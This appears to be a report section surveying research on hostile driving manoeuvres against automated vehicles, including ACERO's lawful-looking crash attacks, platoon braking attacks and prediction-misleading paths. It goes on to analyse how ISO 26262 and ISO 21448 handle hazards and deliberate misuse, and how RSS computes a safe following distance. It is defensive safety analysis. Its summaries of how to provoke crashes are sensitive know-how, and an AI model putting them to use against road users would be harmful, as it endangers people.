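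For 4 seconds, B accelerates as hard as its limits allow. If it has not finished overtaking by then, it brakes as hard as it can for 4 seconds to drop in behind A. It keeps alternating between the two until it is back in its lane.

A chooses its own acceleration with this formula:

*a*_A = estimate of *a*_B + *K*_p(*x*_B − *x*_A) + *K*_v(*v*_B − *v*_A)

Here *a* is acceleration, *x* is position along the road and *v* is speed. Under this formula, A copies B's acceleration and corrects for any difference in position or speed. The constants *K*_p = 0.25 and *K*_v = 0.5 set the strength of the position and speed corrections, respectively. If B is 4 metres ahead and 2 m/s faster, for example, A adds 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 m/s² to its estimate of B's acceleration.

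The attack fails if B gets more than 6 metres ahead of A or behind it within 20 seconds. The researchers chose 20 seconds as the time before an oncoming vehicle would arrive.

Both vehicles can accelerate at up to 4 m/s² and brake at up to 7 m/s², but B can switch between the two more quickly. Under the limits the researchers set, B takes about 1.8 seconds to go from hardest braking to hardest acceleration, while A takes 2.2 seconds. If both began this change together, B would finish about 2 m/s faster than A, ignoring the simulation's limits on speed. Three more seconds at that difference would open a 6-metre gap.

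This is why B escapes from an attacker who only reacts. Such an attacker uses B's last measured acceleration as its estimate. The measurement is only a hundredth of a second old, but A still lags behind each change because its controls are slower.

The anticipating attacker, A, knows about the 4-second timer. In the last second before each switch, it sets its estimate of B's acceleration to zero, so it starts easing off its accelerator or brakes before B does. This head start makes up for A's slower controls, and B does not get away.

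The simulation supports the claim that a weaker vehicle can trap a more powerful one if it knows what the other will do next. Human drivers have long done much the same to people trying to overtake them. However, B is very easy to trap because it follows its timer whatever A does. A real planner would recalculate many times a second and might detect that the car beside it was matching every move. Varying the switching times would also remove A's advance warning. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use software trained on driving data to predict the switches, but in the simulation they gave A the timing. They also did not simulate the oncoming vehicle, so the attack leaves B in a dangerous position but does not produce a crash.

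### ACERO: a search for lawful-looking attacks

Complete driving software is harder to attack than a timer. *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) presents ACERO, a search tool used to attack two such systems in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The systems were Autoware, in which PlanFuzz had found needless stops, and openpilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while a human supervises.

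ACERO searches in a simulator for ways to make the victim crash into a third party. The attacker drives one car near the victim, knows the victim's software, and can measure its speed and relative position. The attacker's car must remain undamaged. It must also obey traffic signals and speed limits and keep to the correct side of the road, so that the attacker could plausibly deny responsibility. The attacker could then program the resulting path into an automated car or try to follow it by hand.

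To tell the software when an attack has succeeded, Song and colleagues turned guidance from the US road safety regulator into seven "missions" for the victim. They wrote these in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold over time. Two examples, put into words, are:

always (distance to the edge of the lane > 0)

always (time to collision with the car ahead > τ)

Time to collision is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap closes, so a 20-metre gap closing at 5 m/s gives 4 seconds. The threshold τ is the time the victim needs to stop under full braking. For car following, the researchers added a human's reaction time to τ.

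The attacker must follow seven constraints. It must obey signals, stay on the correct side of the road and avoid hitting anyone. It must keep a safe distance when following another vehicle and when changing lanes. It must not brake and accelerate at the same time, or use more than 60% of the available throttle, braking or steering, so it cannot slam on the brakes in front of the victim.

The search uses a measure called robustness, which is the victim's remaining safety margin. For a possible collision, this is the time to collision minus τ. At each step, ACERO divides the area that the attacking car can reach into a grid and picks a possible command for each cell. It tries each command in the simulator, rejects those that break a constraint, and carries out the one that leaves the victim the smallest margin. At the next step, it tries only commands that move the attacker in the same direction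 relative to the victim. It continues until the victim fails its mission or the attacker reaches a limit on the number of commands.

Between trials, the simulator has to return to the same starting point. The victim's software keeps recent camera frames, so resetting only the cars' positions is not enough. ACERO therefore restarts the scene and replays all the earlier commands before trying a new one. Even so, one attack took an average of about four minutes on openpilot and nine on Autoware, using desktop computers.

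Song and colleagues tested each mission in two scenes, 14 in all. One scene contained only the road users that the mission required, and the other had extra traffic and varied weather. They ran 500 trials in each scene, so the table gives failures per 1,000 trials.

| The victim's mission | System | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in its lane | openpilot | 101 |
| Follow the car ahead safely | openpilot | 118 |
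| Keep out of restricted areas | Autoware | 0 |
| Respond to static obstacles | Autoware | 14 |
| Respond to cars that cut in | Autoware | 57 |
| Respond to oncoming vehicles in its path | Autoware | 22 |
| Respond to pedestrians, cyclists and other moving objects | Autoware | 29 |

Song and colleagues found 219 attacks on openpilot and 122 on Autoware, a success rate of just under 5% over 7,000 trials. They sorted the attacks into 28 groups by the shape of their paths, 13 for openpilot and 15 for Autoware. The victim hit another vehicle in 57.8% of the attacks, a pedestrian or cyclist in 8.5% and a static object in 7%. In the rest, openpilot left its lane but did not hit anything.

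Almost two-thirds of these attacks were on openpilot, which is not meant to drive unsupervised. A supervising driver might have braked or taken the wheel, but the simulation did not include one. The Autoware results are more relevant to robotaxis, and the search succeeded in about 2.4% of those trials. That rate depends on which scenes the researchers chose and how long they let the search run, so it is not the chance that a hostile driver would succeed on a real road.

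Some of the pedestrian and cyclist collisions counted as attacks were probably ordinary failures that happened with an attacker nearby. Song and colleagues also ran the search without guidance, letting the attacking car drive in any way that met the constraints. The guided search found about 3.5 times as many attacks overall, but in the mission involving pedestrians and cyclists the unguided car did about as well, because Autoware's tracking software often failed to detect small moving objects whatever the attacker did.

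Having to drive lawfully makes the attacker's task much harder. When the researchers removed this requirement for two of the missions, the attacker and the victim collided in 24 out of 100 trials in one and 27 out of 100 in the other. Lawful attacks had succeeded in about 8 out of 100 trials in comparable scenes. A fraudster might accept that lower rate to escape blame, but a vandal willing to damage his own car has no reason to.

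### Why the simulated vehicles crashed

Song and colleagues examined the driving logs by hand to find out why each group of attacks worked. In 13 of the 28 groups, the attacking car blocked the victim's view of something until it was too late. In another ten, the victim's view was clear but its software misclassified an object, lost track of it or predicted its path wrongly. Only five groups exploited the planner while it had correct information.

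In one attack on openpilot, the car in front hid a bend in the road for about a second. Openpilot used few past camera frames, so it lost the information that the road curved and drove straight on into a wall. The researchers believe that a human driver would have seen the bend earlier, remembered it, and slowed down when the car in front blocked the view. This is plausible, but they did not test human drivers.

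In another attack, which resembles one of Wiener's feints, the attacker moved as if to change lanes close to a stationary police car. Autoware detected both vehicles correctly, but its prediction software wrongly assigned the attacker's expected turn to the police car. It therefore predicted that the police car would move out of the way, and the victim drove into it. Without the attacker, the victim stopped normally.

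Attacks that cause an error in perception or prediction are still manoeuvre attacks, because the sensors are intact and the attacker only drives. It would be odd to say that a car has tampered with a camera by blocking its view of a bend. The rule used for traffic cones requires the vehicle to still have a correct account of the objects around it, so on a strict reading only the five planning groups count as interaction-level attacks. Where the error arises does matter for defence, because more cameras in better positions could prevent many of the blocked-view attacks.

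Some of the planning errors were easy to correct. Three of the five groups of errors came from incorrect settings in Autoware. In one case, a setting of zero disabled a step that should have made the victim vehicle slow for an obstacle. When the researchers changed the setting and repeated the attack, the vehicle avoided the crash. ACERO may therefore be more useful for finding bugs than for estimating how vulnerable a well-maintained system would be.

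The attacks also often failed when the weather or the attacker's driving changed. The researchers replayed one attack from each group in 14 kinds of weather. On average, it worked in 36.8% of them against openpilot and in 22.9% against Autoware. They then added random errors of up to 5% to the steering, throttle and braking, to imitate a human driver who could not follow the path exactly. With these errors, the attacks succeeded only about a quarter of the time, even in scenes where they had worked before. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that a human could still carry them out.

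Finally, the simulators did not support automatic emergency braking, a separate system that brakes when a collision is imminent, so the simulated victims did not have it. The system might have prevented some of the crashes, though Song and colleagues point out that such systems can miss pedestrians.

### Accelerating and braking in a line of cars

An attacker may not even need to change lanes. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, simulated a hostile driver at the head of a line of four cars on a busy motorway. The three cars behind used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed or a set distance from the car in front. The attacker's aim was to make the followers crash into one another without being hit itself. In temporal logic, this becomes:

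eventually (two followers come too close) and always (the attacker keeps its distance from the car behind)

In earlier work, the researchers gave the attacker a fixed pattern, such as stop-and-go driving, and searched only for the best timing and strength. In the new version, the attack was a series of throttle or brake commands, one every six seconds, which the software joined with a smooth curve. An optimisation program tried a set of commands, measured how close the following vehicles came to crashing, and used the result to choose the next set.

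In many of the successful attacks, the attacker pulled away, the followers accelerated to close the gap, and the attacker then braked hard. Each follower responds to the car directly ahead, so a disturbance takes time to reach the cars further back and can grow on the way. With the better of the two search methods, Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues found 1,840 attacks that began with the line at its target speed and 1,594 that began from rest.

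The distance between the cars made a large difference. With the fixed patterns, the car behind often hit the attacker at gaps of 2 to 4 metres. When the attacker could choose freely, it succeeded most often at gaps of 7 to 9 metres and least often at 11 metres or more. The researchers suggest that cruise controls could use the larger gaps as a defence.

But these gaps are all short for a motorway. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the lowest target speed in the experiment, a vehicle travels 9 metres in less than half a second. Drivers often learn to leave two seconds, which would be 40 metres. The cruise controllers were also simple and could not change lanes. The experiment is good evidence that one driver's braking can cause someone else to crash in a line of closely spaced vehicles, but we can infer little from it about a robotaxi that leaves a normal gap.

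Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues give two reasons why such attacks might be worse against automated vehicles than against human drivers. A trick that works on one vehicle should work on others with the same software, so attackers could repeat it on a large scale. Attackers can also be more confident that an automated vehicle behind them will not hit them, whereas a human driver may react late. The first reason applies well to a fleet of robotaxis. The second depends on spacing, since in their simulation the attacker was often the one hit when the cars were very close together.

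### Attacks on trajectory prediction

The planner relies on predictions of where other vehicles will go, so an attacker can also drive in a way that causes a wrong prediction.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) studied such attacks on Trajectron++, a widely used prediction model. They used 1,024 left turns that 16 people had made in a driving simulator, in front of or behind an oncoming automated vehicle. The model predicted the turning car's path over the next 1.2 seconds from its positions over the previous 1.2 seconds. They then used the model's internal calculations to find small changes to the turning car's path that would produce a bad prediction.

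Earlier studies often altered the recorded positions directly. Schumann and colleagues found that this could produce paths that no car could drive. In their tests, some required average accelerations of more than 30 m/s², about three times that of gravity, and turns with a radius of less than 5 centimetres. They therefore altered the car's acceleration and steering instead, within realistic limits. They also required that the car could still complete its original manoeuvre, since an attacker who makes the automated vehicle expect a right turn gains little if the altered path then forces them to turn right.

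The attack was much weaker when the attacker had to drive realistically. Without interference, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.115 metres. Changing positions freely increased the error to as much as 4 metres. With realistic driving, the error was about 1 metre in a comparable test, and it fell to 0.25 metres when the attacker also had to keep to the original manoeuvre. An error of that size could still matter in a tight gap.

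The researchers also tried a "false negative collision attack", in which the attacker intends to hit the automated vehicle and tries to keep the model from predicting it. This worked much better, and at least 70% of the generated paths led to a collision that the model did not predict. The model made its prediction when the automated vehicle had just enough room to stop before the intersection, so a mistake would leave the vehicle little or no time to recover.

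This result may be explained by how little warning the attack gave, rather than by a serious weakness in the model. With realistic driving, the largest change to the car's visible path averaged only about 5 to 7 centimetres, and the model's predictions were about as close to the original turns as before. The attacker drove almost normally during the observed period and then turned into the automated vehicle's path. Neither a prediction model nor a human driver could reliably foresee that. Schumann and colleagues call for more robust models, but against a driver who conceals the intention to crash, it may help more to leave extra room or approach intersections more slowly. A vehicle that did this everywhere would be slower and easier for others to obstruct.

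The experiment did not include a planner, and the oncoming vehicle in the recordings drove straight on at constant speed, so the results measure bad predictions, not crashes that a complete driving system would have had. The attacker had full access to the prediction model, which a stranger on the road would not have. An attacker might develop the attack on a similar model and hope it transferred, but Schumann and colleagues did not test this.

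A painted car can produce a similar error without any unusual driving. In a case study in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), camouflage on a vehicle made its apparent position shift by 0.42, 0.77 and then 1.16 metres over three camera frames. The victim's software predicted that the vehicle would drift into the victim's path, and the planner cancelled the overtaking manoeuvre. The vehicle was actually about to turn right. This is deception rather than a manoeuvre attack, because the victim's software had the wrong position for the other vehicle. In the left-turn experiment, the model had the correct positions throughout.

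### Attackers that learn by practice

The attackers described so far have a large information advantage. The attacker in the overtaking case knows the victim's timer, ACERO can run the victim's software repeatedly, and Schumann and colleagues could inspect the prediction model. More recently, researchers have studied what an attacker can do with less information.

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, using a score called a reward. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used it to train a hostile driving agent against simulated vehicles that followed fixed rules. The agent lowered those vehicles' reward, which means they drove worse by the measure used in training. That could be a crash or only a delay. The paper also proposes a defence.

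In August 2026, Emamy, Maugeri and colleagues presented *A Benchmark for Security Evaluation of Adversarial Manoeuvre Attacks in Autonomous Driving* at VehicleSec, a symposium on vehicle security and privacy. The paper provides a common test for such attackers in MetaDrive, another driving simulator. The attacker is "black-box", meaning it has no access to the victim's software. It can act only through physically possible driving, not through false sensor signals, altered messages or tampering with code. Researchers can use the benchmark to train an attacker and compare its results against several victims under the same conditions.

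In preliminary highway tests, a trained attacker raised the victims' rate of mission failure by 10 percentage points. This suggests that an attacker can learn useful manoeuvres without access to the victim's internal workings, which makes the threat more realistic than one that depends on stolen or published code. The increase is more serious if the starting rate was low. A rise from 2% to 12% would be a sixfold increase, while after a rise from 50% to 60%, most failures would still come from the victim's own poor driving. Emamy and colleagues found that their victims differed substantially in how well they drove without an attacker, so the failure rates with and without one both matter. Mission failure also includes outcomes other than crashes. Black-box training still requires many attempts, which are quick to run in a simulator but slow and conspicuous on a street.

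### From simulators to robotaxis

The general principle probably applies to deployed robotaxis too. Any vehicle that responds to its surroundings gives other road users some influence over it, and all the vehicles in a fleet may respond in much the same way. An attacker can also observe robotaxis on public roads for as long as they like. A driver could learn how a vehicle reacts to an ordinary merge without causing a crash, although Song and colleagues are surely right that searching for crashes on real roads is unsafe and impractical.

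The particular attacks are less likely to transfer to robotaxis. Robotaxis usually have more sensors than openpilot, mounted high and facing in several directions, so it would be harder for one car to block their view of a bend or a pedestrian. Companies keep their driving software private, so an outsider cannot replay an attack on it thousands of times. An attack that depends on an exact sequence of reactions may also stop working when the company updates the software. Errors of 5% caused most of ACERO's attacks to fail in a simulator, so differences between the simulator and a real street could well cause more to fail.

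Tests on a closed track would help to settle this. Researchers could have a professional driver try the manoeuvres that worked in simulation on a commercial automated vehicle, using a dummy pedestrian and soft obstacles. The companies could also run such attacks on their own software without putting anyone at risk, and Song and colleagues have sent their findings to 11 of them, including Waymo and Zoox.

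A comparison with human drivers is also missing. If the same lawful manoeuvres made people crash just as often, the attacks would be a problem for traffic in general, not a weakness specific to automation. Song and colleagues expect humans to do better when another car blocks their view, and Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues expect them to be less predictable. Both groups could test their expectations by putting people in a driving simulator where the attacking car follows the same paths.

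Crash records are unlikely to show whether anyone has tried such an attack, because ACERO's attacker is supposed to look innocent. If an attack succeeded on a real road, the police would probably record a collision between the robotaxi and a third party, and might not mention the attacker's car. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried. A company could search its vehicles' recordings for a car that repeatedly appeared just before hard braking or a near miss, but outsiders generally cannot see those recordings.

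## How ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 find hazards

Engineers will test a vehicle against hostile road users only if their safety process leads them to consider such people. For most car makers, that process follows two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers those that arise when a vehicle works as built but still behaves dangerously. Both deal mainly with accidents. ISO 21448 also contains a few phrases about deliberate behaviour, but it is unclear whether they exclude hostile road users from the analysis.

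### From a malfunction to an integrity level

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers the hazard analysis that engineers carry out at the concept stage, before detailed design. They first define the "item", the system under analysis, such as the brakes and their electronics. They then list the ways it could malfunction and the driving situations in which that might happen. A hazard combined with a driving situation is called a hazardous event. The engineers rate each event, set safety goals and check the results.

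A common way to find malfunctions is to consider how each function could go wrong. Brakes, for example, could act too strongly, too weakly, not at all, or without a command.

Each hazardous event gets three ratings. Severity is the extent of the injuries the event could cause. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability is how well the people involved can avoid harm by reacting in time. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) quotes a note in ISO 26262 that counts people near the vehicle, as well as its driver and passengers, among those involved.

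The usual classes are roughly as follows. Each scale also has a zero class, for events that need no further rating.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situation | At least 99% of people could avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% of operating time | 90% to 99% could |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1% to 10% of operating time | Less than 90% could |
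| 4 | – | More than 10% of operating time | – |

Together, the ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines four levels, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). The standard assigns them with a lookup table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, the company's ordinary quality management is enough.

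Suppose a fault makes a car brake hard at 110 km/h on a motorway with a lorry close behind. The collision could kill someone, so the severity is S3. If the car spends 5% of its operating time on motorways with another vehicle close behind, the exposure is E3. At such a short distance, fewer than 90% of following drivers could avoid a crash, so the controllability is C3. The three numbers add up to 9, which gives ASIL C. If the car spent 15% of its time in that situation, the exposure would be E4 and the result would rise to ASIL D. These ratings are illustrative, and another team could justify different ones.

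The safety goal might then be that the car must never brake hard without a command. The parts and software that this goal depends on must meet the requirements for level C, though engineers can lower the level for individual parts by dividing the task between independent, redundant ones.

### Why the ratings assume chance and goodwill

The definition of exposure that Putze and colleagues quote refers to a situation that can be hazardous if "coincident with the failure mode under analysis". The fault and the situation are separate events that happen to occur together. For example, suppose the braking fault occurs once in 10 million hours, a vehicle is close behind 5% of the time, and one in five following drivers fails to avoid a crash. Multiplying these gives one crash per billion hours.

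A hostile driver could tailgate the car on purpose and raise the 5% to nearly 100%, but he would still have to wait for the fault, which would take more than a thousand years on average. So assuming that situations arise by chance does little harm when the hazard is a random fault. The assumption would do much more harm if engineers used the same ratings for behaviour that other people can trigger whenever they like, such as braking for a pedestrian. ISO 26262 does not cover that case, because the brakes are doing what the planner commanded, which is not a malfunction, and the standard excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems.

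Controllability measures whether people are able to avoid harm, assuming they will try. This assumption is reasonable for nearly all drivers, because they do not want to crash. But a driver who wants the car in front to crash is just as able to brake or move aside, and may choose not to.

This matters more for robotaxis, where controllability depends largely on people outside the vehicle. Putze and colleagues recommend also counting the automated system as a contributor to controllability. The rating would then reflect a robotaxi's ability to move out of a lorry's way, for example, and depend less on other people's cooperation.

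### Dangerous behaviour without a fault

A car can also brake unexpectedly on a motorway when nothing is broken. In an example from ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), an automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The lorry behind is in the same danger as before, but a hazard analysis that starts from malfunctions would miss the cause.

ISO 21448 describes how such behaviour leads to harm:

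1. The system has a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in its specification or a technical limitation. In the example, the system is not accurate enough at telling signs from vehicles.
2. A triggering condition activates the insufficiency. Here it is whatever makes this particular sign look like a vehicle.
3. The result is hazardous behaviour, in this case the braking.
4. If the behaviour occurs where it could hurt someone, such as in front of a lorry, there is a hazardous event.
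5. If nobody gains control of the event in time, harm may follow.

Harm has the same meaning as in ISO 26262, injury to people, so a robotaxi that only delays traffic causes no harm. Behaviour includes failing to act. Putze and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that does not increase its distance from a truck carrying loose ice. By the same logic, staying still while someone attacks a passenger could count as hazardous behaviour.

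Putze and colleagues also found a circular definition in the standard, which uses "hazardous behaviour" to define hazards, triggering conditions and insufficiencies but never defines the term itself. They suggest defining it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. This would make the terms consistent, and the definitions would apply whether or not the person who triggered the behaviour did so on purpose.

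The standard also sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, number the resulting areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers try to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. They use test drives and simulations to find unknown hazardous scenarios, which they can then make safe by changing the design. Some scenarios will always remain undiscovered. Area 3 includes both freak accidents and deliberate tricks that nobody at the company has thought of. A freak accident may never happen, but an attacker may be searching for a trick, as the ACERO software did in simulation.

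The 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring vehicles after release so that companies can address problems that appear in service. After the Denver incidents, for example, Waymo could no longer reasonably classify traffic-cone traps as unknown.

### A careless driver cuts in

Suppose an automated vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a motorway. A driver in the next lane, who has not checked his mirror, moves in 20 metres ahead at 20 m/s and stays at that speed. The automated vehicle has to lose 10 m/s before it closes the gap. The gentlest constant braking that achieves this is the square of the speed difference divided by twice the gap:

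10² / (2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s²

That is firm but ordinary braking. If the software does not recognise a lane change until the other car's wheels cross the line, and so reacts a second late, the gap shrinks to 10 metres and the vehicle has to brake at 5 m/s². A loaded lorry behind may struggle to brake that hard.

In ISO 21448's terms, the late recognition is the insufficiency, the sudden lane change is the triggering condition, and the delay followed by hard braking is the hazardous behaviour. With a lorry close behind, this behaviour becomes a hazardous event, and whether anyone is hurt may depend on how the lorry driver reacts.

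The engineers could improve the software so that it notices a car drifting towards the line. They could also limit the vehicle's speed whenever traffic in the next lane is much slower. The standard lists handing control to a person as a possible measure, but a robotaxi has no driver to take over. How sudden a cut-in the vehicle must handle depends on what its developers assume about other drivers, and separate formal models cover those assumptions.

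The analysis uses the other car's position, speed and timing, but not the driver's carelessness. If he had cut in the same way on purpose, the automated vehicle would have needed the same braking. His motive does matter when engineers estimate how often such cut-ins will happen.

### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

ISO 21448 has no integrity levels. As Putze and colleagues describe it, engineers first check whether the severity or controllability of each hazardous event is zero, and do not consider exposure. If either rating is zero, they record the evidence. Otherwise, they set an acceptance criterion, a limit on the risk that may remain. The criterion could require that the vehicle be at least as safe as existing ones, or that its developers reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In addition, no known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk to particular road users, so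 a low average risk does not make a serious danger to cyclists acceptable, for instance.

Putze and colleagues criticise this approach as a step back from ISO 26262, because ISO 21448 never explains why such a coarse rating is enough. They also note that ISO 21448 permits a purely qualitative assessment. Its binding requirements are few and abstract, so two companies could both comply after doing very different amounts of work.

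For companies that do use numbers, an annex shows how to turn an acceptance criterion into a testing target. In words, the formula is:

acceptable rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × chance of a dangerous situation × chance that nobody controls it × chance of injury

Suppose an automated vehicle sometimes reacts late to a cut-in and brakes hard, and the acceptable rate of serious injury from this is one per 100 million hours. Another vehicle is close behind in one in 10 of these cases, its driver fails to avoid a collision in one in 20 of those, and one in five collisions causes a serious injury. With these invented figures, one in 1,000 late reactions causes a serious injury, so the automated vehicle may react late and brake hard once in 100,000 hours.

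The testing time needed to support that claim is −ln(1 − α) divided by the permitted rate, where α is the required confidence level. For 95% confidence, this is about 300,000 hours without an occurrence. Engineers break the risk into parts because testing for the injuries directly would take about 300 million hours.

Putze and colleagues point out that several kinds of behaviour can lead to the same injury, so engineers have to add up the risk from all of them. The probabilities also depend on the vehicle. For example, an ADS that leaves long gaps might tempt more drivers to cut in, so engineers could not simply take the rate of cut-ins from records of human driving.

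The testing formula assumes that hazardous behaviour follows a Poisson distribution, meaning that events occur independently and at a steady average rate. This may be a fair approximation for careless drivers, but not for attackers, who repeat manoeuvres that work. A vehicle could pass 300,000 hours of testing among ordinary drivers and then face the same deliberate cut-in every evening.

### What the 2019 and 2022 editions exclude

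ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Direct misuse can trigger hazardous behaviour, such as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a city and the car ignores a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes the consequences of such behaviour harder to control or more severe. The standard's examples include a driver who falls asleep instead of supervising and a passenger who unbuckles a seat belt.

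ISO 21448:2022 does not apply to "cybersecurity threats" or to "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse. The exclusion for feature abuse could cover much hostile behaviour, and it is broader than the one in ISO's 2019 specification, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which the 2022 standard replaced.

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
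| Feature abuse | "Intentional alteration to the system operation" | "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use" |
| Misuse | Use of the system by a human in a way its manufacturer did not intend | Use in a way the manufacturer or service provider did not intend |
| Not counted as misuse | Deliberate alterations to the system | Deliberate alterations, and use intended to cause harm |
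| Who can misuse the system | "persons", with examples about users | The user or "other road participants" |
| Main application | Driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2 | Automation at Levels 1 to 5 |

The most natural reading of the 2019 exclusion is that it covered tampering, such as hanging a weight on the steering wheel so that the car wrongly detects a driver's hands. It probably did not cover parking in front of a vehicle, because that does not alter the vehicle. But the specification was mainly for driver assistance, where the driver could steer around the obstruction.

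The 2022 edition allows for misuse by people outside the vehicle, which brings more of their behaviour into the analysis. But it also narrows the analysis by broadening feature abuse from alterations to deliberate actions in general, and by no longer counting use "with the intention to cause harm" as misuse. The foreword mentions reworked definitions but does not explain these changes.

### Whose misuse?

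On a broad reading, the exclusion applies to anyone, inside or outside the vehicle, so the analysis covers careless drivers but not hostile ones. The scope refers to deliberate actions without limiting them to users. A table in the introduction lists misuse "by the user or by other road participants", and if outsiders can misuse a system, they can presumably abuse it too. The wording about intending harm also seems to fit a driver who tries to force a robotaxi into a crash.

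On a narrow reading, the exclusion applies only to people who drive, ride in or operate the vehicle. The manufacturer sets an intended use for those people but not for strangers, so a stranger cannot violate it. All of the standard's worked examples of misuse concern drivers or passengers. Other people enter the analysis as part of the vehicle's surroundings, which the same table also places within the standard's scope. A triggering condition is a "specific condition of a scenario", whatever the motive of the person who created it, so on this reading a hostile cut-in would be analysed like any other cut-in.

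The reference to "other road participants" is the main difficulty for the narrow reading, because it implies that someone outside the vehicle can in some sense use it. For example, a pedestrian who steps out because he knows the vehicle will brake is using its braking much as he would use the button at a crossing. He acts deliberately but does not intend to hurt anyone, and the manufacturer could easily foresee what he does. This is probably the clearest example of reasonably foreseeable misuse by someone outside the vehicle.

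A protester who puts a cone in front of an empty robotaxi is harder to classify. He does not intend to injure anyone, so the note about harmful intent does not exclude him. The wider exclusion of deliberate actions might apply, depending on whether blocking a taxi "clearly" violates its intended use, but the standard gives no example that would help decide this.

Under the broad reading, if two drivers cut in at the same speed and distance, only the careless one would belong in the analysis. Engineers often could not tell from a recording which driver was careless, and the vehicle would need to respond to both in the same way. The narrow reading therefore makes more sense for individual manoeuvres, though the text allows either.

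Even under the narrow reading, the analysis covers a hostile cut-in only if engineers think of that scenario, and the standard gives them no method for working out who might want to cause one, or how often. Under the broad reading, the hostile driver might fall outside both safety and security engineering, because the table assigns attacks that exploit "vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, and a vehicle's predictable caution may not count as such a vulnerability.

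The scope of ISO 21448:2022 is clearer about remote assistance. It includes help from a remote user or back office that can affect the vehicle's decisions, if this could lead to a safety hazard. A robotaxi company could therefore use the standard to examine what its support staff do when a passenger reports that someone is blocking the car. Neither exclusion prevents a company from analysing more than the standard covers.

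### Revisions under way

Both standards are under revision, but the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 are still current. ISO's catalogue has listed ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), as "to be revised" since 14 October 2025. A second edition is registered as a project, and its summary, under the French title *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, repeats the 2022 exclusion of feature abuse word for word. This is only weak evidence of what the new edition will contain, because a project this early may carry over the old scope.

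The revision of ISO 26262 is further along. Work on the new Part 3, retitled "Product development at the item level", began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The comment period on a working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* closed on 3 March 2026. The safety company UL predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the finished edition would not appear until 2027.

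The new edition of ISO 26262 is unlikely to bring hostile road users into functional safety. The published scope of the draft *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* still covers only hazards from malfunctions and excludes nominal performance. The revision of ISO 21448 is the better opportunity, since it could settle much of the dispute by stating whether feature abuse includes the actions of people outside the vehicle.

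## Formal assumptions about how other road users behave

When an automated vehicle follows another car, its planner has to assume a limit on how hard that car might brake. If the limit is too low, the vehicle may run into the car, while too high a limit makes it leave such a long gap that it holds up traffic. ISO 21448 leaves developers to choose such limits. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model from the driving-technology company Mobileye, uses the limits to calculate safe distances, and the standard IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions a safety model should include.

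### The safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, based RSS on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They accept that absolute safety is impossible, because a car surrounded by other cars on a motorway cannot stop them from driving into it, and could avoid being surrounded only by staying parked. They aim for a vehicle that never causes an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

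RSS formalises five rules, which in plain words are:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way if others have not given it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

The first rule leads to a formula for the following distance. In the model's worst case, the car in front brakes suddenly while the automated vehicle behind it is accelerating. Let *v*_r be the speed of the rear vehicle and *v*_f the speed of the front car. The rear vehicle accelerates at most at *a* during its response time ρ, and then brakes at least at *b*. The front car brakes at most at *B*.

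- While it is still responding, the rear vehicle covers *v*_r ρ + ½*a*ρ², and its speed rises to *v*_r + *a*ρ.
- It then needs (*v*_r + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) to brake to a stop.
- The front car needs *v*_f² / (2*B*) to stop.

The gap has to cover the difference:

*d* = *v*_r ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*_r + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *v*_f² / (2*B*)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

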